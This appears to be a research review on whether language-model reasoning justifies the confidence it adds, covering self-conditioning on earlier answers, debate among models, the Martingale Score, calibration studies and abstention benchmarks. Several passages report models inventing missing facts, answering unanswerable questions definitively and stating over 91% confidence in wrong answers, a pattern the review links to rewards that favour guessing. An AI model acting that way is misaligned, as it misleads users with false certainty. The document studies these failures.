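*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measures how much it matters whether a model can see its own earlier answer. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability it gave to its choice. Then they asked again. In half the conditions the second prompt showed the first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. The second prompt also included advice that the researchers had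 made up and attributed to another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

The cleanest comparison is between the conditions with blank advice, which gave the model no new information. When the first answer was hidden, the average gap between the model's final confidence and the value given by Bayes' rule was 0.1 percentage points. When the answer was visible, confidence was 21 points too high, and the model never changed its mind.

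Kumaran and colleagues then looked for the cause. The table shows how often the model changed its answer, averaged over all kinds of advice.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

In the second row, all the relevant facts were in the prompt, which counts against the idea that text in the prompt simply overrides knowledge in the weights. Mindless copying doesn't explain the effect either, because the model often rejected wrong answers on an easy task. When deciding which of two numbers is even, it changed its visible answer in 8.8% of cases when the answer was its own and in 74.5% when the researchers had swapped in the wrong one.

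The last row doesn't fit the botanist account well. If a model trusted its own text because it read it as outside testimony, then naming an outside source should have preserved the effect, but the effect vanished. The test isn't decisive, because the prompt described the source as a model of similar size, not an expert. Still, the result better fits the explanation that the model has learned to predict how people talk, and people usually stand by what they have just said. Under either explanation, the model's confidence rises without any evidence to support the increase.

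In the same experiment, the model made the opposite error when its first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed. It moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, leaving its final confidence in its first choice 30 points too low. When the first answer was visible, the two errors largely offset each other, and its final confidence was 9 points too high. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers. These models are old, and the finding that confidence was well calibrated when the answer was hidden may not apply to other models.

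### When both sides of a debate grow surer

In a debate that one side must win, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this to detect overconfidence without knowing who won. They staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning.

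The models' average confidence that they would win should have been 50% throughout the debates. It started at 72.9% and reached 83.3% after the last speech, and in 61.7% of debates both sides ended with confidence of 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves, average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

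By the martingale property, a reasoner can't expect its confidence to move in a known direction, but these averages rose in every version of the experiment. Self-conditioning is a natural explanation. Each model has to argue one side, so it writes mostly reasons why that side is right, and it will become more confident if it treats that text as a fair sample of the evidence. In support of this explanation, confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when the prompt also asked each model to consider why its opponent could win. But the models may also have been playing the part of a confident debater, and the experiment can't distinguish that from self-conditioning.

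### Debate among copies

Other researchers use debate to improve answers, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, answer again, and finally vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with voting on the first answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven question sets with five copies, each of which could read all the others' answers.

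| Model | One copy | Immediate vote | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting works because independent mistakes tend to differ while correct answers agree. Debate can undermine this by spreading one copy's mistake to the others. On simple arithmetic, the Qwen copies' vote was right 99% of the time before any debate, but only 67% of the time after five rounds.

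Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model that works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose each copy's urn holds six balls for A, the correct answer, and four for B. Each copy gives an answer with probabilities that match its urn, then adds one ball for every answer it reads. Five answers add, on average, three A balls and two B balls to each urn, so the expected share of A is 9 out of 15, which is still 60%, though the share may go up or down in a particular debate. They prove that the expected belief in the correct answer never changes, provided that each copy gives every answer equal weight and that the copies whose answers it reads hold, on average, the same belief it does.

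Real evidence, by contrast, raises the average belief in the true answer, as consulting the website did in the museum example. If that belief only fluctuates around its old average, average log loss can't improve. It tends to get worse, because a fall in probability increases the loss more than an equal rise reduces it.

An unchanged average doesn't rule out overconfidence either. In the 60/40 example, the average belief in A rises only from 60% to 61%, while the entropy falls by 71%.

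The theorem stops applying once correct answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed this by freezing any copy that reached the right answer, which raised accuracy on a set of formal logic questions from 50.0% to 68.3% after five rounds. But this method requires knowing the right answer, which is new input. When they instead had copies favour the majority's answer, debate improved but still didn't beat an immediate vote on average.

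Models can sometimes supply the extra weight themselves. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected correctness rises if the copies share confidence scores that are higher for correct answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training improves each copy's private critique of what it reads, which also raises expected correctness. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, as the theorem suggests, but copies of the newer Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of voting from round to round.

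*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents Choi and colleagues' theorem alongside another that gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions. A copy gains nothing on average from reading other copies' answers if it only counts them, but it benefits from their computation if it can check an argument and recognise a good one it wouldn't have found itself.

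### Telling a derived step from a guess

A model has to rely on some of what it has written to reason. For example, to track five cups through a long list of swaps, it has to use the order it wrote down after the previous swap. The question is how much weight it should give each statement.

How much weight a model should give its own statement depends on how much more often it writes that statement when it is true than when it is false. On the earlier questions, the model gives A 60% and B 40%. If it samples a guess from those probabilities, it writes "A" 60% of the time whether or not A is correct, so the guess is not evidence and the belief should stay at 60%. If it instead works out the answer by a method that is right 95% of the time, it writes "A" 95% of the time when A is correct and 5% of the time when it isn't. Writing "A" should then raise the belief to 97%. The worked-out answer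 is evidence, even if its text is identical to the guess, because it includes the result of computation that the earlier estimate lacked.

A model doesn't gain a second piece of evidence by rereading a step it derived, or by repeating the calculation the same way, since it may make the same mistake again. Reaching the result by a different method is stronger evidence. For example, dividing 8,051 by 83 and multiplying 83 by 97 check each other, because a mistake in one is unlikely to match a mistake in the other.

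Welch and colleagues found evidence that a chain of thought can contain both kinds of text. They replaced every mention of the final answer in a model's reasoning with a blank symbol and recalculated the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On general questions about pictures, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's score of 0.50 without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. So mentions of the answer had been inflating the model's confidence whether or not the answer was right.

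Blanking the answer helped much less on mathematical questions, raising the score from 0.12 to 0.20, and blanking random words lowered it to −0.03. Welch and colleagues suggest that random blanks destroy parts of the working that the answer depends on.

Training can teach models to retract earlier answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks with varying numbers of wrong answers inserted into the history. Models without a chain of thought made more mistakes the more errors they saw in their own past turns, and larger models did no better. For Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could work out the current step afresh instead of continuing the pattern.

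Errors within the reasoning itself are harder for models to recover from. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted wrong or misdirecting passages into models' chains of thought. Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the passage with "But wait, let me think again" helped more, but for the worst passages performance still reached at most about half its normal level.

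How much retraction helps also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models after each had made a detectable error. On tasks where step-by-step computation helps, the reasoning models recovered two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper classifies as pattern matching, the chat models recovered more often and had higher overall accuracy (58.4% against 54.1%).

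## Is the confidence gained by longer reasoning justified?

If the earlier sections are right, reasoning should lower both a model's entropy and its log loss when the model can work out or recall the answer from the prompt and its weights. If the necessary fact is in neither, reasoning can't improve on well-calibrated probabilities, and any average fall in entropy is unjustified. Reasoning could still help an overconfident model in that case, but only by making it less sure.

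### Entropy along a chain of thought

*Think or Not?* (2025) tracked both quantities in QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length before it answers. The researchers split each chain of thought into paragraphs. After each paragraph, they stopped the reasoning, prompted for a final answer, and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer. They could then calculate the entropy from these probabilities, and the log loss from the probability of the correct answer.

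In chains that ended with the right answer, entropy fell and the probability of the correct answer rose. The path depended on the task.

| Question set | Kind of question | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Fell quickly in the first steps |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | Right and wrong chains moved steadily apart |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | Right and wrong chains moved steadily apart |
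| ProntoQA | True-or-false deductions from stated rules | Rose, then fell |

The rise on ProntoQA resembles the early divisions of 8,051, where each failed divisor brought the estimate closer to 50%. On CommonsenseQA, the model was more confident in its answers without reasoning than with it, which suggests that much of the reasoning was redundant.

These curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers averaged right and wrong chains separately. For example, a model could reason about covered coins and always end 99% sure of a side it picked at random. In the half of its chains that end correctly, entropy would fall and the probability of the true side would rise from 50% to 99%. Over all the chains, average log loss would rise from 1 bit to 3.33 bits.

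The difference in entropy between right and wrong chains is more informative. QwQ-32B's entropy stayed higher in chains that led to wrong answers, whereas the imaginary model's would be the same in both. Part of this difference was present before the reasoning began, especially on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, so the model's initial entropy partly predicted which questions it would get right.

The researchers also tried stopping the reasoning once entropy fell below a threshold. Across six question sets, this cut token use by 50.8% and raised average accuracy by 1.1%. About half of the reasoning therefore did not improve average accuracy, and any confidence the model gained in that half was justified only if the model had been underconfident before.

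### Certain answers after uncertain reasoning

After a model finishes reasoning, the probabilities of its final words may no longer show doubt. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested this on models that take images as well as text. Each model answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appeared in a photograph. Singal then checked whether entropy was higher when a "yes" was wrong than when it was right, using the same kind of score as before, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

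The entropy of the answer scored 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, and 0.492 for the version of the same model that reasons first. The average entropy of the reasoning tokens still scored 0.647, so some of the uncertainty remained in the text before the answer.

This doesn't happen in every model. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, answer entropy scored 0.716 and reasoning entropy 0.759. InternVL3-8B wrote a chain of thought for only half the questions, and its "yes" answers were wrong 13.1% of the time without one and 6.0% with one. The counts behind these scores are small, since the reasoning version of Qwen gave only 34 false "yes" answers. On a harder set of visual puzzles, the same model's chains of thought were 83% longer before a false "yes" than before a true one, and their tokens had 47% more entropy.

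A model can be nearly certain of its final word while its answer distribution stays wide, as in the earlier example of reasoning that settles on heads or tails. Measuring that distribution requires asking the question several times. Welch and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers remained a reliable sign of correctness when models reasoned, and often became more reliable. Singal always took the most probable token and so had only one run per question, so we can't tell from that experiment whether the answer distribution also narrowed.

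### The Martingale Score

All of these checks need questions with known answers. For other questions, one can test the martingale property, which means that nobody should be able to predict from a model's starting belief which way reasoning will change that belief.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They took many questions, recorded the belief before and after each step of reasoning as a probability b, and fitted a straight line:

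change in b = M × (b before the step) + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so reasoning moves the model further in the direction it already leaned. This is called belief entrenchment.

Suppose beliefs centre on 50% and M is 0.037. A belief of 80% then rises by 1.1 percentage points per step on average, and a belief of 20% falls by the same amount. After ten steps, the 80% belief has risen to 93%.

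The team tested six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket and were about events after the models' training data ended. The opinion questions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For the third kind, a model had to decide from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a machine-learning conference should accept it. The table gives the scores for chain-of-thought reasoning without special instructions.

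| Model | Forecasting | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these except GPT-4o's forecasting score differed significantly from zero. Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, including those from runs with special instructions, 51 were positive. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. Having a model debate a copy of itself helped more, and on forecasting questions no debate score differed significantly from zero.

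Of the six models, only DeepSeek R1 was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and it was significantly less entrenched than the others overall. He, Shirado and colleagues didn't study such models systematically, so their main result is about ordinary chat models that reason when prompted.

To see whether entrenchment did any harm, the researchers compared it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. As with log loss, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, but the penalty for confident mistakes is less severe. On forecasting questions, setups with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, and setups with a Martingale Score around 0.04 had Brier scores above 0.25. This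 link is a correlation across combinations of model, prompt and method, although the paper calls it causal. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the link for paper decisions. Reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, despite the entrenchment.

### Whose belief does the score measure?

The researchers in this study measured beliefs by having a separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each chain of thought and fill in a probability after every step. They didn't use the reasoning models' own confidence figures because such figures are often unreliable.

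The ratings from the judge, GPT-4o, had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with those from three other models and two people, although each person rated only about 20 problems. These high correlations show that the judges ranked the beliefs similarly, but they don't rule out a shared bias, such as being too easily persuaded by a one-sided argument.

The judge's instructions raise two further problems. The judge is told to give its own probability "as an independent observer", so the score describes how the text would move a reader, which may differ from what the writer believes. The judge also sees the whole chain at once, so it can see where the argument is going even though it is supposed to ignore later steps when rating earlier ones.

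If some of that knowledge leaks into the earlier ratings, even a perfectly rational reasoner will get a positive score. The leak shifts each "before" figure slightly towards the belief that follows, so high starting figures predict rises. If a tenth of each change leaked into the earlier rating and the changes varied as much as the starting beliefs, the score would be about 0.09, which is close to the averages for opinions and paper decisions. If the changes had only a tenth of that variance, the score would be about 0.01. Having the judge rate each step before seeing the next would remove the problem. Random errors in the judge's ratings push the score below zero, so they can't explain the positive results.

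Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, because researchers can read the model's probabilities directly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same commonsense multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer conditioned on the previous ones. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift.

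In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes found that language models violated the martingale property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded that the models aren't Bayesian reasoners in general. The follow-up by Kim and colleagues suggests that the violation may be temporary in ordinary question answering. A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, and a model that repeats itself can settle on a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

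### Is the test fair to a reasoner with limits?

The martingale property describes an ideal reasoner, who has no computational uncertainty, so one might object that we can't expect a model that hasn't finished reasoning to satisfy it.

The objection fails for the kind of pattern the Martingale Score detects. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that even a reasoner with limited computing power can, in the long run, hold beliefs that match what it expects to believe later. Correcting a predictable shift in belief also takes almost no computation. If a model's 80% beliefs reliably become 93% after some reasoning, and 93% is justified, the model could have assigned 93% at the start.

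However, a positive score doesn't show whether the model's belief was wrong before or after reasoning. Suppose a model starts out 60% sure of its favoured answer to each of many true-or-false arithmetic questions, and that answer is right 90% of the time. It then works out every answer correctly and becomes certain of it. Its average belief in its original favourite rises from 60% to 90%, which gives a very high Martingale Score of 3. But its average log loss falls from 0.80 bits to 0, because the reasoning was correct and the model had been too cautious beforehand.

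A score of zero doesn't guarantee that the added confidence is justified either. If the model in the earlier 60/40 example treated its sampled guess as certain, its average belief in A would stay at 60%, so it would score zero even though its guess would be wrong in 48% of runs.

The test is therefore useful as an alarm where nobody knows the right answers. Deciding whether the added confidence was justified still takes outcomes.

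### Where reasoning improves calibration

Studies that do compare confidence with outcomes seem to contradict each other. The most favourable, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat versions built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration. The paper's tables give identical figures in every column for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably a mistake, but the other four show the same pattern.

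Reasoning improved calibration mostly by making models less sure. On TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B was right 72% of the time but chose one of the two highest confidence bands, around 85% or 95%, for more than 80% of questions. A reasoning model built on the same base was about as accurate but used a wider range of confidence levels. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the chat model.

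Better accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in calibration. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the chat version (57% versus 64%), but its calibration gap was still smaller (20.9 points versus 24.6).

Yoon and colleagues tested which part of one model's reasoning mattered by removing parts of its chains of thought and having it answer again.

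| Chain of thought | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA gap | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 4.2 | 49.1% | 19.5 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72.2% | 6.3 | 49.4% | 18.7 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 72.6% | 10.9 | 50.0% | 26.2 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 15.0 | 45.7% | 35.9 |

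When the reasoning chain contained only the steps that supported the final answer, accuracy stayed the same but nearly all the improvement in calibration disappeared. This fits the earlier suggestion that the debaters grew more confident because a model treats its own one-sided text as a fair sample of the evidence.

Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident, but its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the hedges lowered confidence in general without singling out the answers more likely to be wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports something similar from 15,282 chains of thought by 15 models. Training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more, but these acknowledgements often didn't predict whether the answer was right.

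The results on factual questions fit the prediction if a model's sense of its own knowledge counts as implicit information. A model that can't recall a name may still be able to try several candidates and find that none stands out. Its confidence then falls and becomes more accurate, even though it has received no new facts about the world.

The reasoning models were still far from well calibrated. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a very hard exam, their Brier scores (lower is better) were between 0.275 and 0.385. The chat models did worse, scoring between 0.416 and 0.459, but a constant confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of the reasoning models.

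### Where it makes things worse

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used 300 statements from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, which labels many of its claims with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, and varied how many tokens the model could use for reasoning.

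Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small token budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, the early rise could be due to chance. The model also guessed too high on average, and this bias grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a similar task about how strongly experts believe that substances cause cancer, the bias grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

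The study uses "calibration" in a different sense, for how closely the model's guesses matched the labels experts had written. It didn't measure the model's confidence in those guesses, which could have been suitably low even when the guesses were bad. The study does show that reasoning is a poor way to recover a panel's judgement when the model hasn't memorised it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how models handle a missing fact. It contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Others are school mathematics problems with everything before the final question deleted.

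Two reasoning models declined to answer a question, or pointed out the problem with it, 24% less often on average than the chat models they were built from. This held even in mathematics and science, the focus of their training. The reasoning models often invented missing information and calculated an exact answer from it.

Longer reasoning didn't help the models abstain from unanswerable questions. As the reasoning budget for one of them, s1.1, grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of unanswerable questions and fell on another. DeepSeek's reasoning model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

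The chains of thought did express more uncertainty, but the final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores lower than admitting that the question has no answer. In a series of models released after each stage of training, abstention fell at the stage that used such rewards.

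### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they asked of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning model or chat model | An answer and the chance that it is right | Better calibration in 33 of 36 cases |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Length of reasoning in one model | The confidence that experts had stated | More upward bias |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Reasoning model or chat model, and length | A reply to a question with no definite answer | 24% less abstention |

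Some of the conflict disappears if we separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of reasoning for longer. Yoon and colleagues also made their models continue by adding "Wait" at the end of the reasoning, but this didn't reliably improve calibration. None of the three studies found that making a given model reason longer reliably improves its judgement of what it knows.

The type of task explains more of the difference. All of Yoon's questions had answers, so a model only had to judge whether it had found the right one. In AbstentionBench, the model had to notice that something was missing from the question, although its training had rewarded it for assuming that questions were complete.

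Whether a model reports uncertainty also depends on the prompt. Yoon asked every model for its confidence, whereas AbstentionBench tested whether models would express doubt without being asked. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when to abstain, both reasoning and non-reasoning models abstained more often. Some of the failure is therefore a failure to report uncertainty that the reasoning has already uncovered.

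Web search made the largest difference in any of these studies, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate labels from 48.7% to 89.3%. The theory predicts such a gain when a model is given a fact it lacked, but this result isn't a fair measure of how much evidence improves judgement. The IPCC prints the label at the end of each sentence, so a search that finds the sentence also finds the answer.

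Search is less useful when no page contains the answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The researchers had calculated these statistics from raw survey data, and no published source states them in that form. In a small trial, web search made the estimates worse in about 60% of comparisons. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro.

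### Reasoning effort in newer models

Many of these results describe models that have since been replaced. The 24% drop in abstention was measured on two open models from early 2025, and the Martingale Scores on GPT-4o and its contemporaries. The growing bias on climate statements was measured only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers now let users set a model's reasoning effort, and several studies from 2026 compare different settings on the same model.

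Hobor and colleagues come closest to testing whether the added confidence is justified, because they measured log loss. They asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics and give a 95% interval for each. Pooled across models, log loss showed no trend across low, medium and high reasoning effort. The intervals became wider with more effort but didn't contain the true value significantly more often. Depending on the model and setting, they contained it only 9% to 44% of the time.

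This roughly matches the prediction, since a model can't derive survey results from the prompt and probably hasn't memorised them. The one clear exception was GPT-5.2, whose median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, so it had some relevant knowledge that took more reasoning to use. Refusals may also hide improvements in other models. Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of questions at low effort, presumably including the hardest, but answered all of them at high effort.

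Some extra effort helps on questions that mix calculation with recall. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5 and asked for its confidence in each answer. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. A quarter of the questions were about things no one could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the best of the 15 models tested usually stated 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options. They were slightly underconfident, because they guessed right more often than that. So a model can avoid false certainty about a fact it lacks, at least when the prompt asks for a probability.

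Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. Confidence after solving was often better calibrated, but on logic problems Sonnet's calibration gap grew from 34 to 47 percentage points, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. This goes against the prediction, because the answers to logic problems can be worked out. On trivia, confidence changed little. *CALIBER* (2026), which proposes a way to train both kinds of confidence, points out that they measure slightly different things. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate whether it will solve the problem, and afterwards it has a particular answer to judge. Sonnet's larger gap still reflects worse calibration, because each kind of confidence should match its own success rate.

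*Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at several effort levels and found that stated confidence in wrong answers averaged above 91%. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with unanswerable questions about videos, found that reasoning has no uniform effect on abstention. The reasoning version recognised 4 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions in one pair of models, but fewer in another. *TRAPSBench* attributes the difference to how developers trained the reasoning, which would also explain why AbstentionBench's result needn't apply to later models.

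More reasoning effort seems to help a model recall facts only up to a point. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) had the model list 20 scholarly references for each of 1,000 papers, and more of the references existed at high effort than at low effort. Gains between the highest settings are much smaller. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses but not "I don't know". In current results from Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 77% of the questions correctly at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum. In earlier results from the firm, GPT-6 Astra's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 44 at high effort and 43 at the setting above. Once a model has searched its memory thoroughly, it needs an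 outside source for the facts it is still missing.

The best evidence that longer reasoning can make the newest models' uncertainty more accurate comes from *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents that carry out experiments. In a preregistered study, the researchers varied the effort of several models on 66 held-out tasks. More effort helped models correct their conclusions. For the Claude 5.5 models and GPT Astra, a score for the quality of their intervals also improved on control tasks at every setting, so these models weren't just widening every interval. But an agent that reasons for longer may also choose different experiments, in which case some of the improvement would come from new input.

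## How can an answer state the uncertainty that remains?

Reasoning can't remove uncertainty about a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the weights, and a single reply doesn't show how much uncertainty remains. If a model assigns a 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another, a user who asks once sees only one of them, usually stated confidently. Stating the remaining uncertainty requires recovering the probabilities behind the reply and checking them against how often the answers are right.

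### Recovering the distribution

The direct method is to ask the same question many times. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then grouped the replies by meaning, usually by having another model reduce each reply to a short answer.

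The model's semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 replies name Paris in some form, it is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

This is the weak version of calibration, because it checks only the top answer. The estimate is also noisy: when the true probability is 70%, an estimate from 50 replies is typically off by about 6 percentage points. The method takes fifty times the computation of a single reply, all of it used to measure the uncertainty.

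### Why pretraining calibrates meanings

Pretraining scores a model only on its next token, so it isn't obvious why its probabilities should be right about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why they can be by showing how a miscalibrated model could lower its log loss. Suppose that on some set of questions a model is 70% confident in its top answer but right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by taking probability away from every wording of that answer until the total reached 60%. This would cut the average loss on whether the top answer is right from 1.00 bits to 0.97. Pretraining minimises log loss, so it should already have found such a simple improvement. The researchers prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss.

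To make the adjustment, a model has to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to answer "Paris", since the reply might begin with "It's" or "The capital". So the theory predicts calibration only where the model can predict from the question alone which answers it tends to give, whether or not they are right.

Only the equivalence between calibration and the lack of an easy improvement has a full proof. The claim that pretraining finds the easy improvements is an assumption with partial theoretical support, so the argument as a whole depends on experiments.

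Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on four families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics, trivia, and facts chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. Nearly all the base models, which have had no training after pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated. So a small model that can answer few questions correctly can still have accurate probabilities, although more of them will be low.

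### What later training and reasoning change

Models trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. OpenAI had found a similar change in GPT-4, but only for the letters of multiple-choice answers.

The type of training seems to matter. The researchers compared three models descended from Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example replies, and that second version after further training on pairs of replies in which one was preferred. Imitation training uses the same log loss as pretraining, and the model it produced stayed fairly well calibrated. Preference training uses an objective that doesn't reward accurate probabilities, and the model it produced was significantly miscalibrated.

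Chains of thought also broke calibration on mathematics, although base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. This fits the theory, because a model can't predict an answer it still has to work out. To test this further, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen models to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models were usually well calibrated when this distribution was easy to predict, but usually not when it was hard to predict, as with chains of thought.

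The base models were underconfident when they reasoned. Suppose that 60% of a model's reasoning chains reach the right answer to each problem and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then right every time, although its semantic confidence is only 60%. That figure is correct for a user who receives one sampled reply but far too low for one who receives the most common of 50 answers. A stated confidence therefore has to refer to the procedure that produced the answer. In this example, moving probability towards the most common answer would also be a justified reduction in uncertainty, because it would lower log loss.

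Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school arithmetic but overconfident on competition problems, so no single correction would work for both. Agreement between replies can still help rank answers, as Welch and colleagues found, but turning it into a percentage chance of being right requires a record of how often similar answers were right.

### Errors that calibration can't prevent

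In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Each reply on its own looks like a remembered fact, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a calibrated model should spread its probability over the whole year. The entropy and the log loss are then both 8.5 bits, so the probabilities are as good as they can be, but a date sampled from them is wrong 364 times in 365.

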